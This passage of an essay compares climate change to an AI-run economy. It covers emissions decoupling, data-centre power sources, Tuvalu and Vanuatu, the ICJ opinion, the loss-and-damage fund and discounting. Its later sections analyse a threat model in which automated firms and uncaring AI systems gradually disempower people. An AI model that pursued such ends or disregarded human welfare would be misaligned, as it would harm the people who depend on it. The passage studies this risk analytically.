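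The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its 32 mostly rich member countries, found that solar power accounted for more than a quarter of the growth in the world's energy supply in 2025. Gas was next with 17 per cent (IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*).

### How growth and emissions can separate

Cheap clean power helps the climate only if it replaces fossil fuels instead of adding to them. Researchers check this by comparing emissions with economic output. They call it relative decoupling when emissions grow more slowly than output, and absolute decoupling when total emissions fall while output grows. If output grows by g per cent a year and emissions per unit of output fall by d per cent, total emissions fall by about d − g per cent. A country with 2 per cent growth therefore emits about 1 per cent more each year if its emissions per unit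 of output fall by 1 per cent, and about 3 per cent less if they fall by 5 per cent.

The result also depends on which emissions one counts. Territorial emissions are those released inside a country's borders. Consumption-based emissions also include those released abroad to make the country's imports, but exclude those released at home to make its exports. If a British steelworks closes and builders import the same steel from India, Britain's territorial emissions fall, but its consumption-based emissions might not.

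Britain's territorial greenhouse gas emissions fell by 54 per cent between 1990 and 2024, while its economy grew by about 80 per cent. Emissions per pound of output therefore fell to about 26 per cent of their 1990 level (0.46 ÷ 1.8). Over those 34 years, emissions per pound fell by about 4 per cent a year and the economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year, so total emissions fell by 2.3 per cent a year.

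The decline remains when imports are counted. *Is green growth happening?* (Vogel and Hickel, 2023) found that Britain's consumption-based carbon dioxide emissions fell by 3.1 per cent a year between 2013 and 2019, and emissions per unit of output by 5.3 per cent. But it estimates consumption-based emissions of 6.9 tonnes per person in 2022, when territorial emissions were a little under 5 tonnes.

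Much of the fall in Britain's emissions came from giving up coal, which generated about two-fifths of the country's electricity in 2012. A tax on carbon from power stations, introduced in 2013, made coal plants unprofitable, and gas and wind power replaced them. The last coal plant closed in September 2024. Britain cannot repeat that cut, and most of its remaining emissions come from cars, boilers, farms and aircraft, which are harder to replace, partly because millions of people own the cars and boilers.

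The table below compares trends elsewhere. The 2025 figures are Global Carbon Project projections from November 2025 and cover territorial carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels.

| | Longer trend | 2025 | Influences on energy use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Net greenhouse gases 37% below 1990 by 2023, with an economy 68% larger | +0.4% | Cold winter; little wind and low rivers, so more gas |
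| United States | Greenhouse gases about a fifth below 2005 by 2024 | +1.9% | Cold winter; expensive gas, so more coal; data centres |
| China | Carbon dioxide more than three times its 2000 level | +0.4% | New clean power reduced coal use in electricity |
| India | Carbon dioxide about three times its 2000 level | +1.4% | Early monsoon, so less cooling; more renewables |

In 2025, emissions rose faster in the United States than in China, reversing the usual pattern. Weather explains part of the year's results in both the United States and India, according to IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, and one year is too short to count as a trend. China's figure is more striking because its power stations burned less coal even though electricity demand grew by 5.2 per cent. China is on the border between relative and absolute decoupling. India is still clearly in relative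 decoupling, with its economy growing several times faster than its emissions.

### The argument over speed

In 2020 Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies of economic growth, resource use and emissions. They often found resource use or emissions growing more slowly than the economy (relative decoupling), but rarely falling while the economy grew (absolute decoupling). They concluded that the rates of decoupling achieved so far could not deliver the large, rapid cuts that climate targets require, and called for strict limits on emissions and policies that reduce consumption.

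Vogel and Hickel examined 36 high-income countries between 2013 and 2019, a period they chose to avoid both the financial crisis and the pandemic. In eleven of them, including Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and Canada, the economy grew every year while consumption-based emissions showed a sustained decline. Vogel and Hickel then took the carbon dioxide the world could still emit with a 50 per cent chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C, and divided it among countries by population. To stay within their shares, the eleven countries would have needed to cut emissions by an average of 30 per cent a year by 2025, compared with the 1.6 per cent a year they had been achieving.

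At their existing rates, the eleven would take an average of 223 years to cut emissions by 95 per cent. The formula for each country is

years = ln(20) ÷ −ln(1 − annual cut)

because a 95 per cent cut leaves one-twentieth. An annual cut of 4 per cent, the best in the group, gives 73 years. Britain's 3.1 per cent gives 95 years, and 1.6 per cent gives 186. The published average is higher because it averages the countries' waiting times, and the slowest countries have very long ones, up to 369 years.

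These calculations assume that each country cuts its emissions by the same percentage every year, so it cuts fewer tonnes as its emissions fall. If Britain instead cut the same number of tonnes each year, it would reach a 95 per cent cut in about 31 years. Neither assumption is obviously right. A country replacing its power stations at a steady pace would cut about the same number of tonnes each year for a while, but the last emissions, such as those from cement and aviation, are likely to be the hardest to remove.

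The 1.5 °C test is also so strict that ending economic growth would barely help a country pass it. On Vogel and Hickel's figures, Britain would have had to be cutting its total emissions by 16 per cent a year by 2025. If its economy kept growing, that meant lowering emissions per unit of output by 17.4 per cent a year. With no growth it would still have needed 16 per cent, about three times the rate it had achieved. Vogel and Hickel reply that governments should cut production that uses a lot of energy and matters less, such as private jets and sport utility vehicles, and expand public services, rather than shrink the whole economy evenly. That would lower emissions per unit of output as well as output. But no country has tried it on a large scale, so there are no results to compare with those of the eleven countries.

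Optimists such as the data scientist Hannah Ritchie argue that past rates are a poor guide, because clean technology became cheap only recently. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars cost far less now than they did in 2013. Vogel and Hickel anticipated this argument and replied that the supply of factories, skilled workers and materials limits how fast a country can replace its equipment, however cheap the new equipment is.

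Events since then partly support each side. The Global Carbon Project counted 35 countries whose fossil emissions fell while their economies grew in the decade to 2024, about twice as many as in the decade before. More than a quarter of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 were electric or plug-in hybrids. But emissions rose slightly in the European Union and the United States that year, and no country has cut its emissions by anything close to 30 per cent in a year except during a war or an economic collapse.

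Missing the Paris goals is far less severe than making the planet uninhabitable. Suppose the whole world cut its fossil emissions by 1.6 per cent a year, the rate that Vogel and Hickel call inadequate. Total future emissions would then be 38.2 ÷ 0.016, or about 2,400 billion tonnes, which would add 1.1 °C of warming at 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. At Britain's rate, the extra warming would be about half that. These estimates leave out deforestation and other gases, and the world as a whole has not started to cut emissions at either rate. They suggest that if every country made cuts like those in rich countries and sustained them, warming would eventually stop, though at a dangerous level.

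### Price, policy, public anger and luck

Comparing countries suggests what drove the correction. In the United States, price drove it almost alone. Coal's share of American electricity fell from about half in 2007 to about 15 per cent in 2024, although Congress never put a national price on carbon. Drilling companies had learned to extract gas from shale rock, and the gas was cheaper than coal. But *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (Razzouk, 2026) reports that power companies burned more coal again when gas became expensive in 2025. After the strait of Hormuz closed in 2026, the world temporarily lost nearly 20 per cent of its supply of liquefied gas, and several Asian and European countries also switched to coal (IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*). Britain could not switch back because it had closed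 its coal plants.

Policy mattered most at the beginning, when solar power could not compete on price. It still affects what solar costs, because lenders charge lower interest when a government contract guarantees a project's income. Dardour and colleagues estimate that national conditions, such as interest rates and the risk of default, explain more than twice as much of the variation in financing costs as the choice of technology does. High financing costs can therefore make a solar farm in a poor country expensive even when the panels are cheap.

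People who suffered from pollution pushed for some of these policies. In December 1952 coal smoke settled over London for five days and killed at least 4,000 people, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act four years later. China has no competitive national elections, but after severe smog in Beijing in January 2013 its government set limits on coal burning around the largest cities, and the air improved substantially within a few years. In both cases the people who made the rules were breathing the smoke too. Breathing the carbon dioxide in outdoor air does not make people sick, so much of the early progress in cutting emissions came from measures that people wanted for other reasons. Germany's Green Party, for example, which helped pass the solar law, owed much of its support to its opposition to nuclear power.

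The world was also lucky to have a substitute for fossil fuels as good as solar power. Governments have supported other clean sources without the same result. Since 2010 the cost of electricity from new hydroelectric plants has risen by 41 per cent, and from new geothermal plants, which use heat from underground, by 53 per cent. Solar panels are small, identical and made in factories, so manufacturers can improve them quickly, whereas engineers have to design each dam for its own valley. If sunlight had been as hard to capture as underground heat, German subsidies might have done little to lower the cost of solar power.

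### What powers AI in 2026

AI companies are now among the world's largest new buyers of electricity, so their choices are a small test of whether these forces still work. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, and consumption by those built for AI rose 50 per cent. In the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) project that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 per cent of world electricity demand.

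This growth has come even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If total energy use rises by half while each task needs a tenth of the energy, AI systems must be doing 15 times as much work. People are also giving them heavier tasks, such as making videos or carrying out long assignments as agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. This is very fast relative decoupling, but total energy use is still rising. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) warns of rebound effects, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people respond by using more of it. It notes that Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and larger purchases of renewable power.

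The table combines the mix of electricity that data centres physically used in 2024, from the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, with Spencer and Singh's projections for 2030. The last figure for coal is the total minus the others.

| Source | Share in 2024 | Output for data centres in 2030 | Added from 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 27% | 360 TWh | Over 200 TWh |
| Nuclear | 15% | Nearly 120 TWh | About 45 TWh |
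| Gas | 26% | About 340 TWh | Over 170 TWh |
| Coal | 30% | About 200 TWh | Under 100 TWh |

So clean sources are on course to meet about half of the new demand, with gas and coal meeting the rest. The balance is worse in the United States, where the IEA expected annual generation for data centres to grow by more than 130 TWh from gas and 110 TWh from renewables by 2030. In China, coal supplies nearly 70 per cent of data centres' electricity.

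Technology companies usually describe their electricity as much cleaner than this, because they count the power they have contracted to buy. Their contracts for renewable electricity equal almost half of what data centres consume. But a solar farm in Texas that offsets a data centre in Virginia produces nothing at midnight, when the data centre runs on whatever the local grid supplies, often gas. Google and Microsoft have promised to match their use with clean power hour by hour by 2030. Spencer and Singh find that companies can match about 80 per cent of hours for little extra cost, but that matching the rest is expensive.

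A contract also helps the climate only if it adds new clean power. Microsoft's agreement to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania would add 835 megawatts (MW). Amazon has agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from another Pennsylvania nuclear plant that was already running, so that plant's other customers may have to switch to power from gas.

Some developers have stopped waiting for grid connections and plan to burn gas on site. By April 2026, companies around the world had planned more than 100 GW of on-site gas plants, nearly all in the United States, but only 5.6 GW was under construction. In June, Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counted 47 GW in the United States. The counts probably differ because they define a project differently. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 GW to be operating worldwide by 2030.

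These companies are choosing gas even though it costs more. A data centre needs power at least 99.999 per cent of the time, but a gas turbine is available for only 85 to 95 per cent of the year, so a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. With the less reliable turbines, the electricity costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, about three times what large industrial customers pay in Texas. The companies accept the higher price because a grid connection can take years and their competitors are not waiting for one. Gas may not save them time, though, because the wait for a new turbine can now exceed five years.

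Judging by American turbine orders, AI accounts for somewhere between a tenth and just over half of the wider boom in gas plants. American buyers ordered about 54 GW of gas turbines in 2025. About a tenth of that was intended directly for data centres, and another 24 GW was for states that have many data centres or are quickly adding more.

Emissions from powering data centres do not yet threaten the climate by themselves. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that these emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, around 2 per cent of emissions from electricity. A century of emissions at that rate would warm the planet by less than 0.02 °C.

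### If AI firms were the main producers and buyers

Automated firms in an AI-run economy would have as much reason as any company to buy the cheapest electricity. If that were solar power, they would stop burning coal without anybody having to persuade them, and competition would speed up the change. But clean power happened to be both cheap and safe for humans, and competition rewards the cheapest method whether or not it is safe.

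Cooling a data centre by evaporating water usually takes less electricity than cooling with air alone, so it can be cheaper, but it uses up fresh water that a dry town may need. Solar power would also become a problem at a large enough scale. A large solar farm takes up about two hectares per megawatt, so if all of today's 2,400 GW stood on open ground, it would cover 48,000 square kilometres, an area equal to about 0.3 per cent of the world's cropland. A hundred times as much solar capacity would need an area equal to almost a third of that cropland. Firms would probably build in deserts first, where land is cheap and the sun is strong. Once the deserts were full or too far away, farmers would have to outbid these firms to keep using their fields.

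The onsite gas plants show that a buyer in a hurry may choose gas even when clean power is cheap. Today's AI companies face pressure from customers, employees and governments to limit their emissions, but some still pay extra to burn gas because a delay would cost them more. Firms in Critch's production web would compete at a faster pace and face none of those pressures.

Early support for expensive clean technology might partly survive in an AI-run economy. AI companies have signed agreements linked to 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, which are unlikely to produce commercial power before about 2030, and they are backing new kinds of geothermal plant. Like Germany's support for solar power in 2000, this gives manufacturers a reason to build the first units. The companies are acting partly because they need steady power, as automated firms would too. But automated firms would have no similar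 reason to pay for technology whose only advantage is that it spares people harm. Germany paid for solar power because its voters wanted it, and those voters could also change the law when the bill became too high.

Public anger still has some effect on the industry. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI installed more than 400 MW of gas turbines to run a data centre before it had enough power from the grid. Nearby residents, many in neighbourhoods already heavily polluted by industry, complained about the fumes, and civil rights and environmental groups threatened to sue because the turbines had no air permits. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines, with emissions limits, and the company removed others as its grid connection came into service. The residents did not get the plant closed, and the concessions they did get depended on a county agency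 that had legal power over the company and answered to local people.

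## Island states, poor countries and people not yet born

Tuvalu, a Pacific country of nine low coral islands, has no equivalent of the county agency that Memphis residents could turn to. Its population of about 10,000 emits roughly 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, as much as the whole world emits in about eight seconds. A century at that rate would warm the planet by less than half a millionth of a degree. Vanuatu, a more mountainous Pacific country with about 330,000 people, emits in a year what the world emits in about three minutes.

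Neither country can slow the warming by cutting its own emissions. Their people cannot vote in the countries that emit most, and they buy too little for a boycott to matter. Larger poor countries have somewhat more influence, and people not yet born have none. The big emitters' treatment of these groups is the best evidence in the history of climate change of what happens to people when a harmful economy does not depend on them.

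### What Tuvalu and Vanuatu stand to lose

Most of Tuvalu lies less than three metres above the sea. NASA scientists reported in 2023 that the sea there had risen about 15 centimetres in 30 years, and that by 2050 much of the land and infrastructure would lie below today's high-tide level. People might have to leave long before the islands disappear, because salt water spoils the groundwater and the pits where families grow taro, a root crop.

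Low-lying islands can gain land even as the sea rises. In 2018 Paul Kench and colleagues compared aerial photographs with satellite images and found that Tuvalu's land area had grown by 2.9 per cent between 1971 and 2014, as waves piled sand and broken coral onto the shores. The new land floods as easily as the old. Tuvalu has also used sand from its lagoon to build about seven hectares of higher ground beside the capital. So the islands may well survive, but people may be able to live on them only behind expensive defences.

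Vanuatu has high ground, but it lies in the path of cyclones. In 2015 Cyclone Pam caused damage and losses worth about 64 per cent of the country's annual output. Warmer seas make the worst storms windier and wetter, but cyclones struck Vanuatu long before people warmed the planet, so only part of such a loss counts as climate damage.

In 2023 Tuvalu signed a treaty with Australia, the Falepili Union, which took effect the following year. Under it, Australia offers permanent residence to 280 Tuvaluans a year by ballot. Applicants don't have to show that climate change has harmed them, and those who move can return whenever they like. About 8,750 people, more than four-fifths of the population, entered the first ballot in 2025. At 280 a year, moving the whole population would take nearly forty years. Australia also promised to keep recognising Tuvalu as a state however much land it loses to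 the sea.

In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before it makes security arrangements with any other country. Australia wanted this largely to limit Chinese influence in the Pacific. In the early 2000s, when rivalry with China was weaker, Australia had reportedly refused a request to take in Tuvaluans. Tuvalu needed help both times, but the second time it could also offer something Australia wanted.

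### What the world court decided

Vanuatu turned to international law to address climate change. Northeastern University's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) traces the campaign to a group of Pacific law students in 2019. Vanuatu's government took up their idea, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, what international law requires of states on climate change. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025.

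They held that every state has a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not it has signed a climate treaty. The United States therefore still has this duty after leaving the Paris Agreement. The duty is to make a proper effort, so a state breaks it by failing to take the measures within its power, not merely because warming continues. Emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself, but a government may act unlawfully if it fails to regulate its companies, or subsidises fossil fuels and licenses new exploration without due care for the climate.

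The judges said that a state seeking compensation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between another state's unlawful conduct and its own loss. It has to show that climate change caused the event, and then how much of the damage came from the state it is suing. The judges rejected some governments' argument that so many countries contribute to warming that nobody could prove which of them caused a particular loss. They also rejected other governments' argument that the connection should be presumed. A legal analysis from the University of Auckland suggests that the judges treated the science as settled only for the overall increase in heatwaves, floods and droughts, so a claimant would still have to prove its case for a particular flood.

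The judges also said that a state does not necessarily cease to exist if it loses its land, which matters a great deal to Tuvalu. They did not name any state as responsible or say how much anyone owes.

The opinion is not binding, and the court could hear a later lawsuit between two states only if both had accepted its authority. China, the United States, Russia and Indonesia have not accepted it in general, and India's acceptance has wide exceptions. Many European states have accepted it, so Vanuatu could most easily sue some of the governments that already do more than average to cut emissions. Even a binding judgment depends on the UN Security Council for enforcement, where China, Russia and the United States each have a veto. The United States used its veto in 1986, after the court ruled against it in a case brought by Nicaragua.

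Vanuatu went back to the General Assembly, where 141 states voted on 20 May 2026 to welcome the opinion and call on all states to comply with their obligations, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Eight voted against, including the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and 28 abstained. The American delegate objected that the text treated a non-binding opinion as binding and interfered with each country's right to run its own energy policy. The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026) reports that negotiators dropped from Vanuatu's draft an international register of climate damage, which would have collected evidence for future claims. In 2027, the UN Secretary-General will report on ways to improve compliance.

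National judges can still rely on the opinion, and that may prove to be its main effect. A small country persuaded the world's highest court and most governments that it was right, but has not yet received any money as a result.

### The loss and damage fund

Diplomats use the phrase "loss and damage" for climate harm that countries have failed to prevent or adapt to. Poor countries asked for help with it for three decades before governments agreed in 2022 to create a fund. Rich countries accepted the fund on the understanding that paying into it would not be an admission of liability. As the International Court of Justice noted, governments had already agreed when they adopted the Paris Agreement that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for compensation, so the payments are legally closer to aid than to damages.

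By late 2025 governments had pledged a little under $800 million and paid in roughly half. Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated in 2018 that developing countries would suffer $290 billion to $580 billion of such losses a year by 2030. If they are right, all the pledges since 2022 would cover half a day to a day of losses. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about growth and adaptation, but even if it were ten times too high, the pledges would cover less than two weeks.

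The fund's first test came on 26 August 2026, when a flood struck the Trisuli Valley in Nepal. The flood was part of a disaster that killed thousands of people, according to ABC News' *UN climate fund promises just $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (2026). Nepal's ministers blamed climate change and, within five days, asked the fund for help. Almost two months later, the fund's board provisionally set aside $21.6 million, Awale (2026) reports in *Not the best climate for climate finance*. The campaign group Fill The Fund puts the cost of recovery at $4.71 billion in *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), so the grant would cover less than 0.5% of it. The grant still needed final approval, according to CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026).

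When delegates met at the Antalya summit that November, the fund had still not approved any full requests. Its chief executive, Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, told Pacific leaders there that it had to move "from being ridiculous to being relevant", according to PINA's *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action* (2026). Developing countries wanted a procedure for paying out quickly after a disaster and a call for rich countries to contribute more. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, reports that the final text mentioned quick payments only indirectly and no longer referred to adequate and predictable resources. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that public pledges of climate finance to developing countries fell by more than 70 per cent in 2026.

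### Tracing damage to particular emitters

If a court did order someone to pay, it would have to decide how much. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimate how much economic damage each large fossil fuel company caused between 1991 and 2020 by making heatwaves hotter. They work in three steps:

1. They run a simple climate model with all the world's emissions, then again without one company's carbon dioxide and methane. The difference is the warming due to that company. They repeat this about a thousand times with different plausible settings. For Chevron, the result is about 0.025 °C by 2020.
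2. They use 80 simulations from more detailed models to work out how that global warming changes the five hottest days of the year in each region. ExxonMobil's emissions made those days 0.036 °C hotter on average.
3. They apply a relationship between hot days and economic growth, which they estimated from past records. In the tropics, making the five hottest days 1 °C hotter lowers that year's growth by more than one percentage point. In cool regions it has little effect.

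If a tropical region with a $100 billion economy lost exactly one percentage point of growth per degree, ExxonMobil's 0.036 °C would cost it about $36 million in a year. The full calculation also includes the two or three years that growth takes to recover, and the greater harm that extreme heat does when the average climate is warmer.

The emissions of 111 companies cost the world $28 trillion over 30 years, with a range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Saudi Aramco accounts for $2.05 trillion, Gazprom for $2 trillion and ExxonMobil for $1.91 trillion. South America, Africa and south-east Asia had the largest proportional losses, while the United States and Europe, where most of the biggest investor-owned companies have their headquarters, lost much less.

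The totals are more certain than the figures for single events, as Chevron's results show:

| Heat that Chevron's emissions made worse | Best estimate of losses | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| All regions, 1991–2020 | $1,980 billion | $790 billion to $3,570 billion |
| India, 1998 | $1.9 billion | $0.3 billion to $4.7 billion |
| France, 2003 | $3 billion | $0.05 billion to $7 billion |
| Russia, 2010 | $2.8 billion | a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion |
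| United States, 2012 | $28.8 billion | $4 billion to $61 billion |

This weakness matters because lawsuits are usually about one event in one place. In the Russian case, the range includes the possibility that Chevron's emissions helped the economy.

The economic step is the most open to dispute, while the climate steps are much better established. Richard Newell and colleagues (2021) tested 800 ways of estimating how temperature affects national output and found that the results varied enormously. In December 2025 *Nature* retracted a different, widely cited estimate of climate damage after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted it. The retraction shows how sensitive such estimates can be, though it does not make Callahan and Mankin's numbers wrong.

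Their method also leaves out the oil that other companies would probably have sold in Chevron's place. The total includes damage from fuel that customers chose to burn, but not the benefits they got from it. Callahan and Mankin answer that a useful medicine does not excuse a manufacturer who fails to warn of its side effects. This reply is good where a company hid what it knew, as the deception lawsuits allege, but weaker for decades when it had nothing to hide. For an emitter responsible for 5 per cent of the world's emissions, the damage falls from $4.2 trillion if counted from 1850, to $3.3 trillion if counted from 1977, when Exxon made its first accurate forecast, and to $2.5 trillion if counted from 1990.

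In another respect the estimates are too low, because they cover only heat. Victims of Hurricane Helene's floods in North Carolina could not easily use the method, according to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors*.

The same calculation would work for a country's emissions, so it could help Vanuatu meet the causation test. But the International Court of Justice said that a state is liable for unlawful conduct, not for emissions as such. Vanuatu would therefore have to subtract only the emissions that proper effort would have prevented, and there is no agreed way to measure those.

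By May 2025, no claimant had won damages for climate harm on the theory that emitters are liable for their share of it, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025). That month a German court decided the case of Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer who lives below a glacial lake. He wanted the power company RWE to pay about €17,000 towards flood defences, in proportion to its share of the world's emissions. The judges agreed that a large emitter can in principle be liable for harm on another continent, but they dismissed his claim because experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1 per cent.

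### What is harm in 2126 worth today?

Most of the people whom today's emissions will affect are not yet alive. Governments that weigh their losses against present costs usually discount them, which means giving a future dollar less weight than a present one. The formula is

present value = damage ÷ (1 + rate)^years

At a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth $249 billion today ($1 trillion ÷ 1.014^100). At 4.5 per cent, it is worth $12 billion. A government that uses the lower rate should be willing to spend about twenty times as much to prevent the same harm.

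These two rates come from one of the main disputes in climate economics. In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern advised his government that the world should cut emissions quickly and deeply, because climate change would cost at least 5 per cent of world output each year, while preventing the worst of it would cost about 1 per cent. Nordhaus, who favoured modest cuts at first, replied that the case for urgent cuts depended on Stern's unusually low discount rate. When he put assumptions similar to Stern's into his own model, the recommended carbon price rose about tenfold.

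Both economists used the same formula for the rate:

rate = impatience + (weight × growth)

"Impatience" is the discount applied to later welfare just because it is later. The rest of the discount reflects the expectation that future people will be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. The weight measures how much less. At a weight of 1, a dollar matters half as much to somebody twice as rich. The Nordhaus figures below come from a later version of his model.

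| | Impatience | Weight | Growth in income | Rate | $1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 1.45 | 2.1% | 4.5% | $12 billion |

Stern thought it wrong to care less about people because they are born later. He discounted their welfare by 0.1 per cent a year, only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus based his discount rate on what investors earn. At 4.5 per cent a year, $12 billion grows to about $1 trillion in a century, so he could argue that people in 2126 would be better off if $50 billion were invested than if it were spent on a climate policy that saves them $1 trillion.

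The weakness in Nordhaus's argument is that nobody is setting up that investment for the people whom the damage will hurt. Returns on American shares will not automatically reach a family in Tuvalu. Stern's critics also had a fair point, because with a weight of 1 his formula would require fairly poor people today to sacrifice a lot for descendants who will probably be much richer. In 2018 Moritz Drupp and colleagues published a survey of about 200 economists, whose median answer for the discount rate was 2 per cent. At that rate, the trillion dollars is worth $138 billion. The US Environmental Protection Agency also used a rate of about 2 per cent when it estimated the damage at $190 per tonne.

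### Passing the bill on

A low discount rate does not help future people if nobody acts on it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011) that each generation has a reason not to act. Burning fuel benefits people now, while much of the harm comes after they die. The next generation inherits a warmer planet, but most of the benefits of cutting emissions would go to the generation after it, so it has the same reason to keep burning fuel and again leaves the harm to its successors.

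The problem between generations is harder to solve than free riding between countries. Barrett's ten countries can threaten to stop trading with one another, and each gains if all of them cooperate. People in 2126 can't refuse to trade with people in 2026 or offer them anything in return.

Gardiner's account works best if generations never meet, but they overlap, and most parents care what happens to their children. Earlier generations also pass on benefits, such as the cheap solar panels that German customers helped to pay for. The philosopher John Broome has suggested that governments could get round the problem by borrowing to pay for emissions cuts. Later generations would inherit more debt along with a better climate, but they would still be better off overall, and nobody alive today would have to make a sacrifice. Broome thinks people today ought to bear the cost themselves, but he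 is willing to settle for a second-best plan that they might accept.

### What courts have done for the young

Young people have taken governments to court, with some success. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law was partly unconstitutional because it set no adequate targets after 2030. Using an estimate of how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit, the judges found that the law would let people use up nearly all of that amount by 2030, so those who were young in 2021 would later have to accept drastic limits on their freedom. Within months parliament raised the target for cutting emissions by 2030 from 55 to 65 per cent and moved the date for net zero from 2050 to 2045. But the court rejected the claims of people from Bangladesh and Nepal who had joined the case.

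In Montana, 16 young people sued the state under its constitution, which promises a clean and healthful environment for "present and future generations". A judge ruled in 2023 that the state could not forbid its agencies from considering greenhouse gases when they review new projects, and the state's supreme court agreed in December 2024. In 2025 the legislature limited how much these reviews can affect permits.

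On 9 April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women, who argued that heatwaves endangered them and that Switzerland had done too little about emissions. The same day, it rejected a case by six young people from Portugal against more than 30 countries, because the six had not gone to the Portuguese courts first and most of the countries had no legal responsibility for people living in Portugal. Switzerland's parliament responded to the Swiss ruling by declaring that the country was already doing enough.

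Germany changed its law the most, probably because its constitution lets judges strike down a statute and its politicians would soon face an election in which climate was a major issue. The claimants in all these places were already alive. The German judges said the state must protect future generations, but that people not yet born have no individual rights they could enforce.

### What people could lose along with their jobs

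Most people in rich countries are in a much stronger position than Tuvaluans or the unborn. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of this strength to companies and governments needing these people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending, so companies have to attract people both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxes, which gave them a reason to educate their citizens and, over time, to let them vote. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

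Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes if AI removes these needs. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps living on dividends or a state income, but have less and less say in how the economy develops. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities. A state income may not stop the first from leading to the second, because people would be relying on a government that no longer needs them.

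Their main real-world example is the "rentier state", which lives on oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens and can therefore ignore them. The evidence for this is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo looked at countries over a much longer period and found no such effect on average. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast the needs that helped create them. But Norway's police, judges and voters are still Norwegians, so its example may not apply where AI has taken over those roles.

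The table compares what three groups could use to influence those who harm them. The last column assumes that Kulveit and colleagues are right about where automation leads.

| | Tuvaluans | People not yet born | People in an AI-run economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Big emitters hardly need it | None | AI does it more cheaply |
| Taxes | None to the big emitters | None yet | A small share of revenue |
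| Votes | One at the UN, none in the big emitters' elections | None | Perhaps, but with less effect |
| Something to trade | Military position, fishing rights | Nothing | Land and shares, while courts protect them |
| Allies with power | Some governments, voters and judges | Parents and other living people | Possibly AI systems that care about people |

People who lost their jobs to AI would at first be in a stronger position than Tuvalu, with property, legal rights and governments of their own. If those eroded, they would have to rely on appeals to fairness, as Vanuatu did when it won a favourable opinion and 141 votes. Tuvalu got more practical help by bargaining with Australia, but people might have nothing to offer that an AI-run economy needed.

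Discounting would also serve such people badly. If automated firms grew by 20 per cent a year and used that as their discount rate, they would value $1 trillion of damage in 30 years at about $4 billion today. A high rate makes some sense when everyone is getting richer. In absolute disempowerment, people would not share in the growth, so the usual reason for giving their future losses less weight would not apply.

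### Allies among the powerful

Climate victims have had supporters in the countries that harm them. The Netherlands and Singapore were among the sponsors of Vanuatu's resolution (Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office, *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026). Both are rich, but they are also low-lying and have their own reasons to fear rising seas. Callahan and Mankin work at American universities, and German teenagers went to court over emissions that will also harm Bangladeshis. These people live on the same planet as the victims and can imagine being flooded or too hot themselves.

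The AI systems running an economy might neither care about people nor need the same air and water. Developers are trying to train AI systems to care about people, and if that works, humanity could have better advocates than Tuvalu has ever had. If it fails, people would depend on whether the systems shared their physical needs. The climate precedent is discouraging, because even with sympathetic allies, the victims of climate change have obtained a fund that could cover only about a day of their losses.

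### Would people let it happen?

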